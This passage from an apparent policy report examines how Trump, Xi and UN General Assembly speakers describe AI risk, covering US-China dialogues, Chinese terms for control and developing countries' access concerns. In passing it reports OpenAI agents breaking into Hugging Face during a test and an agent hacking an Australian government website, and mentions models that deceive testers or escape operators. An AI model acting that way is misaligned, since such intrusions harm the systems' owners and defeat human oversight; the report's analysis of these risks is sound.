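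"Whoever wins AI, wins" resembles Vladimir Putin's remark in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world. It may be true, but history only partly supports it. The United States built the first atomic bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union had one four years later, and the two countries went on to limit their arsenals by treaty. The claim also depends on the winner controlling what it has built, which Amodei, Hinton and the signatories of the Call doubted. AI powerful enough to settle the contest between nations would be correspondingly dangerous if it escaped control, so its power is also a reason for caution.

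Trump's strongest point is about China, which had not signed the Call and would benefit if only the United States paused. But Støre and Stubb had asked for common standards and a way to verify them, which would restrain both countries. Verification might fail, but Trump had told the same assembly a year earlier that AI could help verify a ban on biological weapons. A small laboratory can make those weapons, while the largest AI models require data centres that use as much electricity as a city and are much harder to hide. Trump cannot easily believe that a biological weapons ban can be verified and dismiss verification for AI without trying it.

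He also said that America led China "by a lot". If so, America can more easily spend a few extra weeks testing before each release. He claimed that China alone was "happy" about the campaign against AI, but a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson criticised the calls for a slowdown as "fear-mongering" that same day, Scribner reported. China may have feared pressure to slow down too, or simply disliked American company heads setting the terms. Trump discussed AI with Xi Jinping that autumn.

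Trump's comparison with climate change weakens his argument. He told the UN that the people now afraid of AI had said "we'll all be dead in 12 years because of global warming". The 12-year figure comes from a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel, which found that emissions would have to fall by almost half by 2030, a deadline that has not yet passed, to keep warming to 1.5°C. The scientists did not predict that everyone would die, although some politicians and campaigners spoke of the end of the world. Trump also said that the planet had been cooling, but it has been warming. Kovac described Trump's claim that climate change is a hoax as false. AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) noted the overwhelming scientific consensus that people are causing climate change.

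The people warning about AI are also a different group from those who warned about the climate. The most prominent warnings that month came from the heads of AI companies, including Musk, and from Hinton, who helped to invent the technology. Even if they had all been wrong about the climate, that would be little evidence of whether a model can get round its safeguards.

Past warnings about AI are a better comparison. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, but the expected flood of fake text did not follow its release. Thousands of people asked for a pause in 2023, and civilisation survived even though the laboratories carried on. These cases are good reason to discount the next warning somewhat. But experts have also erred in the other direction, as when the White House expected in 2016 that human-level AI was more than twenty years away. By September 2026 the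 evidence also included an actual break-in at Hugging Face.

Trump has treated warnings about both climate change and AI as moves in an economic contest. In 2012, as TIME recalled, he tweeted that the Chinese had created the concept of global warming to make American manufacturing uncompetitive, and in 2026 he said that fear of AI served China. He has also twice withdrawn the United States from the Paris climate agreement, so a government that hopes he will sign an AI treaty should probably take the parallel seriously.

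### What can the Justice Department do?

Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and there is evidence for this. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and his administration had delayed the release of the company's Mythos model, according to Scribner. The power to delay a model's public release is a considerable guardrail.

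The Justice Department is less suited to the job. Prosecutors usually act after a crime, which may be enough to deter fraud but cannot undo an epidemic. American hacking law mostly punishes people who break into computers intentionally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and it is not obvious that any person intended it. Prosecutors also have no laboratory to find out what a model can do, so they would depend on the testing that Trump's opponents want to make mandatory.

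Other countries have a further problem, because the department works for the United States. On 23 September, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had hacked into a government website, according to a headline on the radio station site that carried Rozen and Slattery's report. Australia can ask the United States to investigate, but under Trump's approach it would have no say in the rules that might have prevented the attack.

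### Advisers and supporters

David Sacks, who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, backed him in September, arguing that Altman and Amodei could control the pace of AI themselves, without a regulatory framework. This is a fair challenge to anyone who warns of disaster while training a larger model, but it conflicts with Trump's own reasoning. If whoever wins AI wins, a company that slows down alone lets a competitor win, which is why Altman and Amodei wanted rules that applied to every company.

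Musk is the most important dissenter. He spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024 and worked for him in early 2025, but he joined the September warnings. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, had gone further in October 2025 by signing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence, or AI in Trump's new vocabulary, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

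Republicans in Congress have also resisted him. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from Trump's main tax and spending bill a measure, supported by Sacks, that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Many of those senators were defending their states' powers or protecting children online, so the vote is poor evidence that they feared losing control of machines. Voters often have more local objections. Schwartz cites a Gallup poll from March 2026 in which nearly half of respondents strongly opposed building AI data centres in their area. Some of them may worry about their electricity bills and never have heard of Bostrom, but Trump treats opposition to data centres and fear of extinction as one conspiracy.

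### Denial, acceptance or a dispute over control

Trump publicly denies that AI could cause human extinction or escape human control. His word "hoax" rules out even a small probability, and the only reason he has given for this is the record of the people who disagree with him. He does acknowledge other dangers. He described how a deepfake could lead to nuclear war in 2024, warned of biological weapons in 2025 and promised to be careful in 2026. These all involve people using technology badly, and he seems to find such dangers easy to believe in.

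Some of Trump's supporters may accept a chance of catastrophe to beat China, and the argument for winning first makes most sense when the people making it accept that risk. Trump has not said that he does. To accept the risk, a leader would have to estimate it or at least admit that it exists, but Trump has told voters that they can have the growth without the risk.

Trump is most consistent about who should control AI. He objected to a "globalist scheme to control" it and wrote that the only control it needs is a president. He does not object to power over AI companies as long as he holds it, and his administration has used that power against Anthropic. There is a respectable principle here, since American voters can remove a president but not the officials of an international body. But he assumes that somebody can control the most capable systems, whereas Støre, Stubb and Andy Burnham were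 asking whether anybody would be able to.

The guardrail Trump describes depends on the president being strong and smart. His term ends in January 2029, and he has not said what should restrain AI if his successor lacks those qualities.

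## How do China's leaders describe the danger?

In 2018, Xi Jinping told senior officials that AI must be safe and controllable. He has led China ever since, and his wording has changed so slowly that specialists notice even a single new phrase. Britain has had six prime ministers since then, so a change in British language may only reflect a change of speaker. China also abolished its limit on presidential terms in 2018, so Xi has no fixed date for leaving office, whereas Trump's term ends in January 2029.

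### How to read a Chinese leader

Xi is China's president, but most of his power comes from leading the Communist Party. Li Qiang, the premier, heads the government and ranks below him. Neither man regularly takes unscripted questions about AI, so China has no counterpart to Joe Biden's "It could be" or Andy Burnham's answers to the Liaison Committee. Outsiders must rely on official texts, which differ in authority.

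The Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior officials, holds study sessions several times a year. An expert usually lectures, Xi draws the conclusions, and the state news agency, Xinhua, publishes a summary that omits any questions or disagreements. A Party resolution carries more weight because the Central Committee, which has about 200 full members, approves it after months of drafting, and officials across the country have to implement it.

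A *readout* is a government's account of a meeting. Each government writes its own and chooses which of the other leader's remarks to include. A Chinese readout is therefore better evidence of what Xi wanted people to hear than of what Trump said.

Like other leaders' prepared speeches, all these texts are better evidence of policy than of private views. Several offices have probably reviewed a new phrase before Xi uses it.

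### "Safe, reliable and controllable"

At a study session on 31 October 2018, Xi told officials to guard against AI's potential risks and ensure that it was *anquan, kekao, kekong*, or "safe, reliable and controllable". This became his standard phrase on AI risk. Most of the published summary of the session concerns how China could lead in AI, which he called a strategic technology.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and it appears in the terms for both "food safety" and "national security". Keir Starmer's government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its AI institute, but a Chinese translator could use the same name for both. Translators working from Chinese into English have to choose between the two words, and their choice can change how the danger is framed. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*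 (2026), Xi talks about the "safety risks" of AI, which suggests accidents. The Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), uses *anquan fengxian*, which could equally mean "security risks" and suggest hackers or hostile states.

*Kekong*, "controllable", is even harder to interpret. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says "control" may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An American chip that works perfectly is not controllable in that last sense if Washington can stop its sale. A chatbot that accurately describes the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 may be doing what its user asked, but the Party would want to stop it, and Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist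 values". Neither example involves a machine acting against the intentions of the people running it. Coding every use of *kekong* as a reference to loss of control would therefore make Xi's position in 2018 seem much closer to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI than it was.

### The official line, 2023 to 2025

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration. The Chinese government asked for tests based on levels of risk and for cooperation against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. It also addressed the behaviour of the machines themselves, asking developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

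Much of the Initiative was about other countries, though. China objected to technological monopolies and to "exclusive groups" that keep others from developing AI, objections clearly aimed at American limits on the sale of advanced chips. It asked for a greater voice for developing countries and supported UN talks about an international institution to govern AI. The September 2026 Call for Control, which China did not sign, contained a more cautious version of that last idea.

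In July 2024 the Central Committee adopted a long resolution on economic and social reform. One clause committed the Party to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". It follows passages on workplace accidents, food and medicines, biological hazards and cybersecurity, so the drafters apparently considered AI a possible source of public emergencies. They were writing for Chinese officials, who would have to build the oversight systems, and had less reason than a diplomat to make China look responsible abroad.

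Xi led another study session on AI on 25 April 2025, where he said the technology brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He repeated his 2018 phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" but added technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Planning an emergency response implies that prevention may fail, which the 2018 phrase did not. Barack Obama had proposed a similar approach in 2016, when he compared defence against AI threats to public health. But Xi gave far more attention to making China self-reliant in chips and software, so the session belongs mainly in the competition frame.

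At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, according to the translated summary published by Geopolitechs (2025). He said countries urgently needed to agree on how to balance development with *anquan* (safety or security), and he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The main danger he described was unequal access, which the proposed organisation was meant to remedy. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which his government released the same day and Xinhua carried, described AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". Governments that felt shut out by Washington could contrast this with Trump's plan, which he had launched three days earlier by promising to win the AI race.

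### Xi says "loss of control"

On 17 July 2026, Xi attended the Shanghai conference in person for the first time. In the official English version of his speech, *Full text* (2026), he lists questions that humanity has to answer, beginning with "How to get along with thinking machines?" Xi asked this seriously, whereas Vladimir Putin had joked in 2017 that excavators do not think.

He said AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity". Much as he had told the Politburo in 2025, he said countries needed laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end, he asked countries to constantly refine their measures "to forestall loss of control".

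The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, is plainer than *kekong*, because it describes a failure rather than a desirable quality. Arcesati writes in DigiChina that this was Xi's first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically. He had warned of it in January at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. Arcesati also points to his distinction between "inherent and secondary risks". An inherent risk would come from the model itself, such as a tendency to deceive its testers, so Xi may be worried about flaws in how developers build AI as well as about how people use it. But she doubts that Chinese leaders mean the same thing by loss of control as Western safety researchers do. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal the day before had treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. That is closer to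 the passive loss of control that Yoshua Bengio's team describes, in which people gradually hand over their decisions.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group pays more attention to where Xi placed the risks in his Shanghai remarks. Safety used to come last in Chinese leaders' remarks on AI, if it came up at all, but in Shanghai it was the second of Xi's four main points. Lu attributes the change to Chinese models approaching the frontier, since existential risk had seemed remote while they were behind.

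Like Li, Xi spoke at length about access. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization had been founded. He opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reported as a rebuke to the United States for its curbs on technology. The speech combined the loss-of-control, misuse and unequal-access frames with a complaint about a rival. Xi did not mention extinction, weapons or superintelligence, and he did not say how likely a loss of control was or ask anyone to slow down.

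### What Chinese and American leaders agreed

US presidents have discussed AI with Xi at five meetings since 2023. The table compares what each side made public.

| Meeting | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, November 2023 | Talks to address the risks of advanced AI and improve safety | A government dialogue on AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
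| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump: "We talked about it" | Agreement to hold a government dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for incidents | An "AI" dialogue and the same channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump: "joint guardrails"; Bessent: humans in military decisions | AI "always remains under human control" |

At Woodside, Biden and Xi agreed only that their officials would talk. The officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that both countries should send technical experts alongside senior officials in future, because the Geneva meeting stalled.

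Biden and Xi were more definite in Lima, where they affirmed that people, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is the only one of the five meetings where both governments' written accounts name a particular decision that machines must not make. Neither president gave up much, since neither is likely to have wanted a computer to start a nuclear war. They also left a gap, because an AI system could still analyse radar data and produce a false warning of incoming missiles, which a president would have only minutes to question.

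The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A Fox News interviewer asked him whether he and Xi had agreed on guardrails so that AI "does not go crazy", and he said they had talked about it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Chinese foreign ministry announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments on 19 May, before the White House had formally done so. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the two countries "leading AI powers" that had to work together.

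### Washington, September 2026

Xi arrived in the United States on 23 September, the day after Trump told the UN that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Before their talks, Trump posted that he expected to discuss AI at length but wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and he claimed that China wanted the same (reproduced in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

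*President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, seems to partly contradict Trump. Xi said that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse. But Trump was partly right, because Xi proposed to continue the dialogue and exchange views on risks and benefits, and did not ask for limits on what either country could build. Xi also said the two should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", which sounds like another objection to American chip controls.

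In China's account, Trump sounds more worried than he had in public. Xinhua's Chinese text, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), has him saying that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. Ten days earlier he had called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The remark would be a striking change if he made it in those terms, but this is a Chinese summary of what he said, and the remark may refer to benefits such as wealth rather than to danger.

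The U.S. and China announced a dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the channel at meetings the weekend before, while Trump was publicly dismissing guardrails. Roytburg (2026) noted this contrast in the headline *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

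The channel could still be valuable. If an American laboratory's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick call could prevent retaliation, provided that the laboratory had told Washington and that Beijing believed the explanation.

The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions of the agreement, and the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout. By November, Chinese officials were using Trump's term when they described his views but not when they described Xi's. In the Chinese account by Yang and Wang, Trump wants more cooperation in farm products, energy and *chaoji zhineng* (super intelligence), while Xi uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI when he warns about its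 risks. The account makes Trump's interest in AI sound commercial, but Chinese officials wrote the summary, so this may reflect their editing as much as his priorities.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary. He gave no details, according to the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In September he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, so even this vague phrase was a concession, though he did not extend it to other countries. The headline of a Euronews report published on the day of the meeting, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), is consistent with Trump being willing to discuss AI with one powerful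 rival but not to accept rules from the rest of the world.

According to Xinhua, Xi said the United States and China should work together to guard against AI's risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". China's account does not mention guardrails. The Global AI Governance Initiative had used nearly identical wording three years earlier, before that autumn's warnings and break-ins. The more important change is that in 2023 China had asked developers to keep AI under control, and now Xi was asking the two countries to do it together, though he did not say how.

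Bessent reported a third point, telling the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reported that he counted this among the trip's major achievements. But no written statement released after the talks included this point, and neither the English nor the Chinese version of Xinhua's account mentions military AI.

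If Bessent was right, the agreement covers far more than the one in Lima, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "control", because an officer who spends ten seconds approving each target on a list compiled by a machine is still involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The presidents may have agreed in conversation and left the text for later, or Bessent may have made a general remark by Xi sound more specific than it was. Until China confirms Bessent's account, it is much weaker evidence of Chinese policy than the Lima agreement.

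### Concern, standing and the Party's control

The best evidence that Chinese leaders are really worried comes from texts they wrote for their own officials. The Central Committee put AI oversight in the same passage as food safety and biological hazards, and it had little need to impress anyone there, whereas a diplomat might mention human control in a speech to impress foreigners. Scientists at the Shanghai AI Lab have also developed their own tests for extreme risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank that opposes trading chips for Chinese safety promises. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's. Carnegie concluded that recognition of the most extreme risks was "no longer one-sided". That describes China's experts better than it describes Xi, who has not publicly named an extreme outcome.

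There is just as much evidence that the language is useful to China. Talking about risk lets Xi present his country as the responsible power while Trump rejects international rules. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), China could also blame the danger on American companies racing each other to AGI. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the Washington summit, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they cited new AI partnerships with 28 countries. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing in DigiChina, sees the new organisation in Shanghai as an attempt to compete with the United States over global governance and to get poorer countries to use Chinese technology.

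China's reaction to the calls for a slowdown fits neither explanation neatly. Xi should have welcomed them if he only wanted to use safety against the United States, whose companies were ahead and had most to lose from a pause, or if he feared losing control of AI above all else. Instead, his government dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering". Beijing saw the calls as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke's earlier column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk that worried the Americans, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up. A government that believes it is behind can think a danger is real and still decide to catch up before dealing with it.

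The Party's wish to keep its own power explains more of the record. The Party wants to control what chatbots tell people, which chips China depends on and who may use the strongest models. A system that ignored its operators would threaten the Party as well as everyone else, so Xi can sincerely want AI "always under human control" while also caring a great deal about who controls it. This motive also makes it hard to interpret some steps that seem to involve a sacrifice. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese authorities have discussed limiting overseas access to China's most capable models. The limits could keep dangerous capabilities from criminals, but Arcesati thinks they might equally reflect a fear of leaking valuable technology.

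Since July 2026, there has been reasonable evidence that Xi includes AI systems that escape human control among the things the Party must control, though not that he ranks them near the top. The incident channel could provide a better test. Reporting that a Chinese model had escaped its operators would embarrass the Party and might reveal weaknesses to its main rival. It would not improve China's standing among poorer countries, so the most likely reason to report the incident would be concern about the model itself.

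## What do leaders of countries without leading AI companies say?

Xi offered the 5,000 training places to governments whose countries have no frontier AI company. That describes nearly all of the UN's 193 members, and few of their leaders have given a speech mainly about AI. The UN's General Debate comes closest to a yearly sample of their views, because each government chooses its own subjects.

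Not every speaker at the UN General Assembly is a leader. In 2023 the Assembly heard 136 heads of state and government and 40 ministers, according to the United Nations. Leaders tend to speak more plainly than ministers and stray further from the session's official agenda, so a country's tone can change just because a different person gave the speech. Speakers also have to cover wars, debt and the climate, and may leave out AI only because something else was more urgent.

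### How many speakers mention AI?

António Guterres raised AI in the 2017 debate and later recalled that only two other leaders had used the term. AP counted three speakers who did so that year, which matches his recollection if it included him.

In the 2023 UN General Assembly debate, the first after ChatGPT's release, AI featured in 39 speeches, or roughly one in five, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023). The observatory belongs to Diplo, a foundation that trains diplomats, and *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats its figure. AP reported only "more than 20" speakers mentioning AI. It may have counted before the debate ended, but AP and Diplo also disagreed about what to include. AP's examples were Namibia, North Macedonia, Argentina and East Timor, but Diplo listed Namibia and East Timor under digital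 development rather than AI.

No published count of the states that mention AI at the UN General Assembly seems to cover every year since 2014. A researcher could produce one from the University of Birmingham's *United Nations General Debate Corpus*, a searchable archive of speeches since 1946. For 2024, the thematic summary in Digital Watch Observatory's *79th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 79)* (2024) attributes remarks about AI to roughly 40 states. The 2023 summary gives 38, close to the published figure, so interest probably held steady. Diplo drafted the 2023 summary partly with an AI system, which is another reason to treat these numbers as approximate.

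Far fewer speakers mention extinction or loss of control. Digital Watch Observatory's *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)* (2023) lists Israel, Britain, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Malta under the heading "Existential threat?". Malta should not count, because its prime minister was trying to reassure people. Monaco should be added, because Prince Albert II placed AI among the "existential threats that we are facing", so the total is still four.

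| Year | Speeches that mention AI | National speakers who presented extinction, an existential threat or machine control as a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3, including Guterres's | No count |
| 2023 | 39 | 4 |
| 2024 | About 40 | 1 or 2 |

The 2024 figure includes Bangladesh, whose interim leader, Muhammad Yunus, was worried about existential risks from "autonomous intelligence". The doubtful case is Chile. Just Security reported that its president, Gabriel Boric, asked the Assembly to remember the novelist Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not harm humanity. These numbers are too small to show a trend, but they do show that a rise in talk about AI is little evidence of a rise in talk about catastrophe.

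Even in 2023, AI was a minor subject. By Diplo's count, 2.51 per cent of the words in the debate were about digital technology of any kind, including AI. UN staff analysed speeches by 178 leaders and ministers and found that the main shared concerns were climate, development and peace (UN News, *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns*).

### September 2023, from Netanyahu to Abela

| Speaker | Office | Main danger | Remedy |
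|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel | Prime minister | AI-driven wars, and machines that control people | Quick cooperation among leading nations |
| Oliver Dowden, Britain | Deputy prime minister | Misuse, accidents and loss of control | A summit, and testing by governments |
| Albert II, Monaco | Ruling prince | Cyberattacks and autonomous weapons | Global ethical rules |
| Ralph Gonsalves, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | Prime minister | Several existential threats, AI among them | More global action |
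| Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore | Foreign minister | Unintended war, possibly nuclear | Talks at the UN |
| Giorgia Meloni, Italy | Prime minister | Workers whom nobody needs | Global rules and ethics for algorithms |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | President | Abuse of people's images and privacy | A human rights framework |
| Robert Abela, Malta | Prime minister | Exaggerated fear | Better public services, and cooperation |

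Netanyahu gave the strongest warning by a head of government. According to the Jewish news agency JTA, he devoted the last six minutes of his UN General Assembly speech on 22 September 2023 to AI, a few days after discussing it with Elon Musk. He listed lost jobs, crime and the manipulation of minds, and called AI-driven wars "even more disturbing". He then warned of a possible "even greater threat", which he said had once been science fiction, that "self-taught machines could eventually control humans". Boris Johnson had mentioned terminators at the General Assembly four years earlier, but then rejected pessimism about technology.

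He said the leading nations had to act together even though they were competitors, but he proposed no rule or institution. At the end he advised combining human and machine intelligence, which would be little help against machines that had stopped obeying people. He spent longer on the benefits than on the dangers, and admitted that his vision of abundance sounded "like a John Lennon song". He said that a handful of nations would lead AI's development and that Israel was already among them, although no Israeli company makes the leading general-purpose models.

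*Weighing Benefits, Risks of Digital Revolution, Speakers in General Assembly Urge Action*, the United Nations' summary of the day's speeches, reduces all this to one sentence about avoiding dystopia and does not mention what Netanyahu said about machines controlling people.

Dowden spoke the same day. He also represented a country with a leading AI company, since Britain is home to Google DeepMind. He quoted the extinction statement and told governments that they would ignore "this expert consensus" at their citizens' peril. Rishi Sunak acknowledged a month later that there was no consensus among experts.

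Albert and Gonsalves used the word "existential" more loosely. Albert's examples were cyberattacks on hospitals and aid operations, and weapons that decide whom to kill, none of which would end humanity. Gonsalves complained that the world was doing little about existential threats from climate change, nuclear weapons and newer technologies such as AI. He said more about the other threats than about AI, and had already warned of a "nuclear Armageddon" over Ukraine, according to the United Nations' verbatim record, *A/78/PV.12* (2023).

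Balakrishnan described how a catastrophe could happen. AI-enabled weapons can act almost instantly, so leaders have less time to decide, and a misunderstanding could escalate before anyone corrects it. He pointed out that there were several narrow escapes during the Cold War even without such weapons. His warning is the most useful of those from 2023 because he identified a cause that governments could do something about. It is also about people handing decisions to machines in a hurry, so accepting it doesn't require believing that AI will rebel.

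Abela's speech is better known for dismissing the danger. In the official text, *Speech by Prime Minister of Malta Robert Abela at the 78th session* (Abela, 2023), he blamed "lurid media headlines about the 'Machines Taking Over'" for making people afraid of the future. One transcript in circulation has "deluded" instead of "lurid", which makes him sound more contemptuous. He told leaders to harness AI for the public good, "not fear it as a coming catastrophe", and cited Malta's six pilot projects, in areas such as health care and traffic management, as an example.

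He did not argue that machines could not take over, but the fears he named were about jobs and "human effort" becoming obsolete. He also said that AI needed global action. In the same speech, he called climate change clearly the biggest threat to the planet and said rising seas threatened "the very existence" of island countries like his. He may have had little patience for a hypothetical threat when his country's existence was physically threatened.

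Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, worried that people could no longer agree on facts, and she wanted rules for generative AI. But she said AI was not an immediate focus for many because the climate crisis was taking up all their attention. In the same speech, she pointed out that 735 million people had been chronically hungry in 2022.

Other leaders spoke of current harms or new threats. Boric said that a mother had gone to the police hours earlier because boys at school had used AI to make pornographic images of her daughter. Hamza Abdi Barre, Somalia's prime minister, spoke of "new and terrifying threats" without naming one. Gaston Browne of Antigua and Barbuda, which was already struggling to stop weapons smuggling, feared that organised criminals would acquire autonomous weapons. He insisted that this was no "dystopian novel" and wanted a treaty against such weapons by 2026.

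### Exclusion, dependence and extraction

Many poorer countries' leaders fear that AI will work well but that their own people won't have access to it. Lazarus Chakwera, then Malawi's president, told the 2024 debate that the present arrangement empowered some nations and gave them "unfair advantages over others". The year before, Indonesia's foreign minister had asked for developing countries to have access to safe and secure AI. Balakrishnan reminded the Assembly that more than two billion people still had no internet connection.

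Some leaders wanted more than access to AI. A country can have plenty of AI and still depend on a foreign company that sets the price, chooses the languages and can withdraw the service. In 2024 Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, Brazil's president, described an "oligopoly of knowledge" and an unprecedented concentration of power in companies based mostly in rich countries. He wanted "emancipatory" AI that reflected the needs and diversity of the developing world. According to AP, Aisén Etcheverry, Chile's science minister, said at a UN-sponsored event in 2023 that countries left behind by earlier technology needed their languages, cultures and histories represented in AI.

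The harshest criticism is that AI is the latest product of colonial extraction. Denis Moncada, Nicaragua's foreign minister, told the 2023 debate that his people had made the "advances of the conquerors" possible "with our blood and resources", and demanded a full share of the benefits. In 2025 Brazil warned against a predatory race for critical minerals, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo asked that mining respect its economic sovereignty, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA80*. Neither country was talking only about AI, but both objected that poor countries supply the materials while rich ones keep the technology.

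These leaders usually call for countries to share computing power, training, data and the ability to build AI systems as well as use them. Narendra Modi had argued for this in Paris, and several presidents proposed ways to do it on the first day of the 2025 debate. Türkiye's president wanted the UN Technology Bank for the Least Developed Countries to help close the gap, and said AI must not become "a new tool of domination". Uzbekistan's president proposed a mechanism for exchanging AI models and practical solutions in health care, education and culture. Mozambique's president wanted African countries to help write the standards.

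Funding is the weak point of the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024. Governments promised to help developing countries build AI capacity but, according to Just Security, asked only for "innovative voluntary financing options". A voluntary fund is better than none, but it leaves poorer countries dependent on the generosity of richer ones, which is what they had complained about.

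Richer countries use this frame too. Germany said in the 2023 debate that AI could deepen divisions if only a few benefited. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, warned in 2025 of a dystopia of polarisation and human rights abuses. In 2026 he said AI would worsen inequality "unless we are properly prepared for it", and announced a global AI hub in South Korea that would bring together development banks, companies and researchers. He was offering to share capacity with his own country at the centre, much as Xi had done with Shanghai.

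### Zelensky and the arms race

Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, had more direct experience of AI's military uses than almost anyone else at the UN General Assembly. He told the Assembly on 24 September 2025 that the world was living through "the most destructive arms race in human history", because it now included AI (President of Ukraine, *Speech by the President During the General Debate*, 2025).

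He said drones used to be so expensive that only strong countries had them, but now even simple ones could fly thousands of kilometres. Cheap drones had created "dead zones" dozens of kilometres wide in Ukraine, where nothing could move. He asked what would happen when small terrorist groups and drug cartels could get every type of drone. He also expected drones to soon fight other drones and attack people, with no human involved "except the few who control AI systems".

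Zelensky's claim about the most destructive arms race is hard to defend as history, because the United States and the Soviet Union built enough nuclear weapons to kill hundreds of millions of people. He also said that the drones responsible for the dead zones were working "without AI – yet", so the destruction he had seen showed what cheap drones could do, and his claim about AI was a forecast. The forecast was reasonable, since each step he described was a small extension of something already happening.

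He wanted global rules on AI in weapons and said they were as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. This puts him mainly in the catastrophic-misuse frame, because he feared wars that people would start, and he blamed Vladimir Putin by name. Netanyahu instead had in mind systems that escape their operators.

Zelensky also offered a much bleaker remedy in the same speech. He said that "weapons decide who survives", that international institutions were too weak to stop any war, and that Ukraine would begin exporting its own tested weapons. A treaty on military AI would rely on such institutions, but his positions are consistent because a country under attack cannot wait for a treaty and still has more reason than most to want one.

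### Lula and the race

On 22 September 2026, Lula said a handful of technology companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries". He also accused them of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel on AI, and said failing to regulate the companies would be an "unforgivable historical omission". China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported his speech alongside Donald Trump's from the same day.

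As in 2024, Lula blamed a few powerful companies. He had complained earlier that they kept the knowledge to themselves, and now he also objected to the speed and recklessness of their competition, as the 2023 pause letter had. The panel he defended had warned a day earlier that safeguards were failing, so he was also lending support to that warning. Nothing in his reported remarks suggests that he feared machines beyond control.

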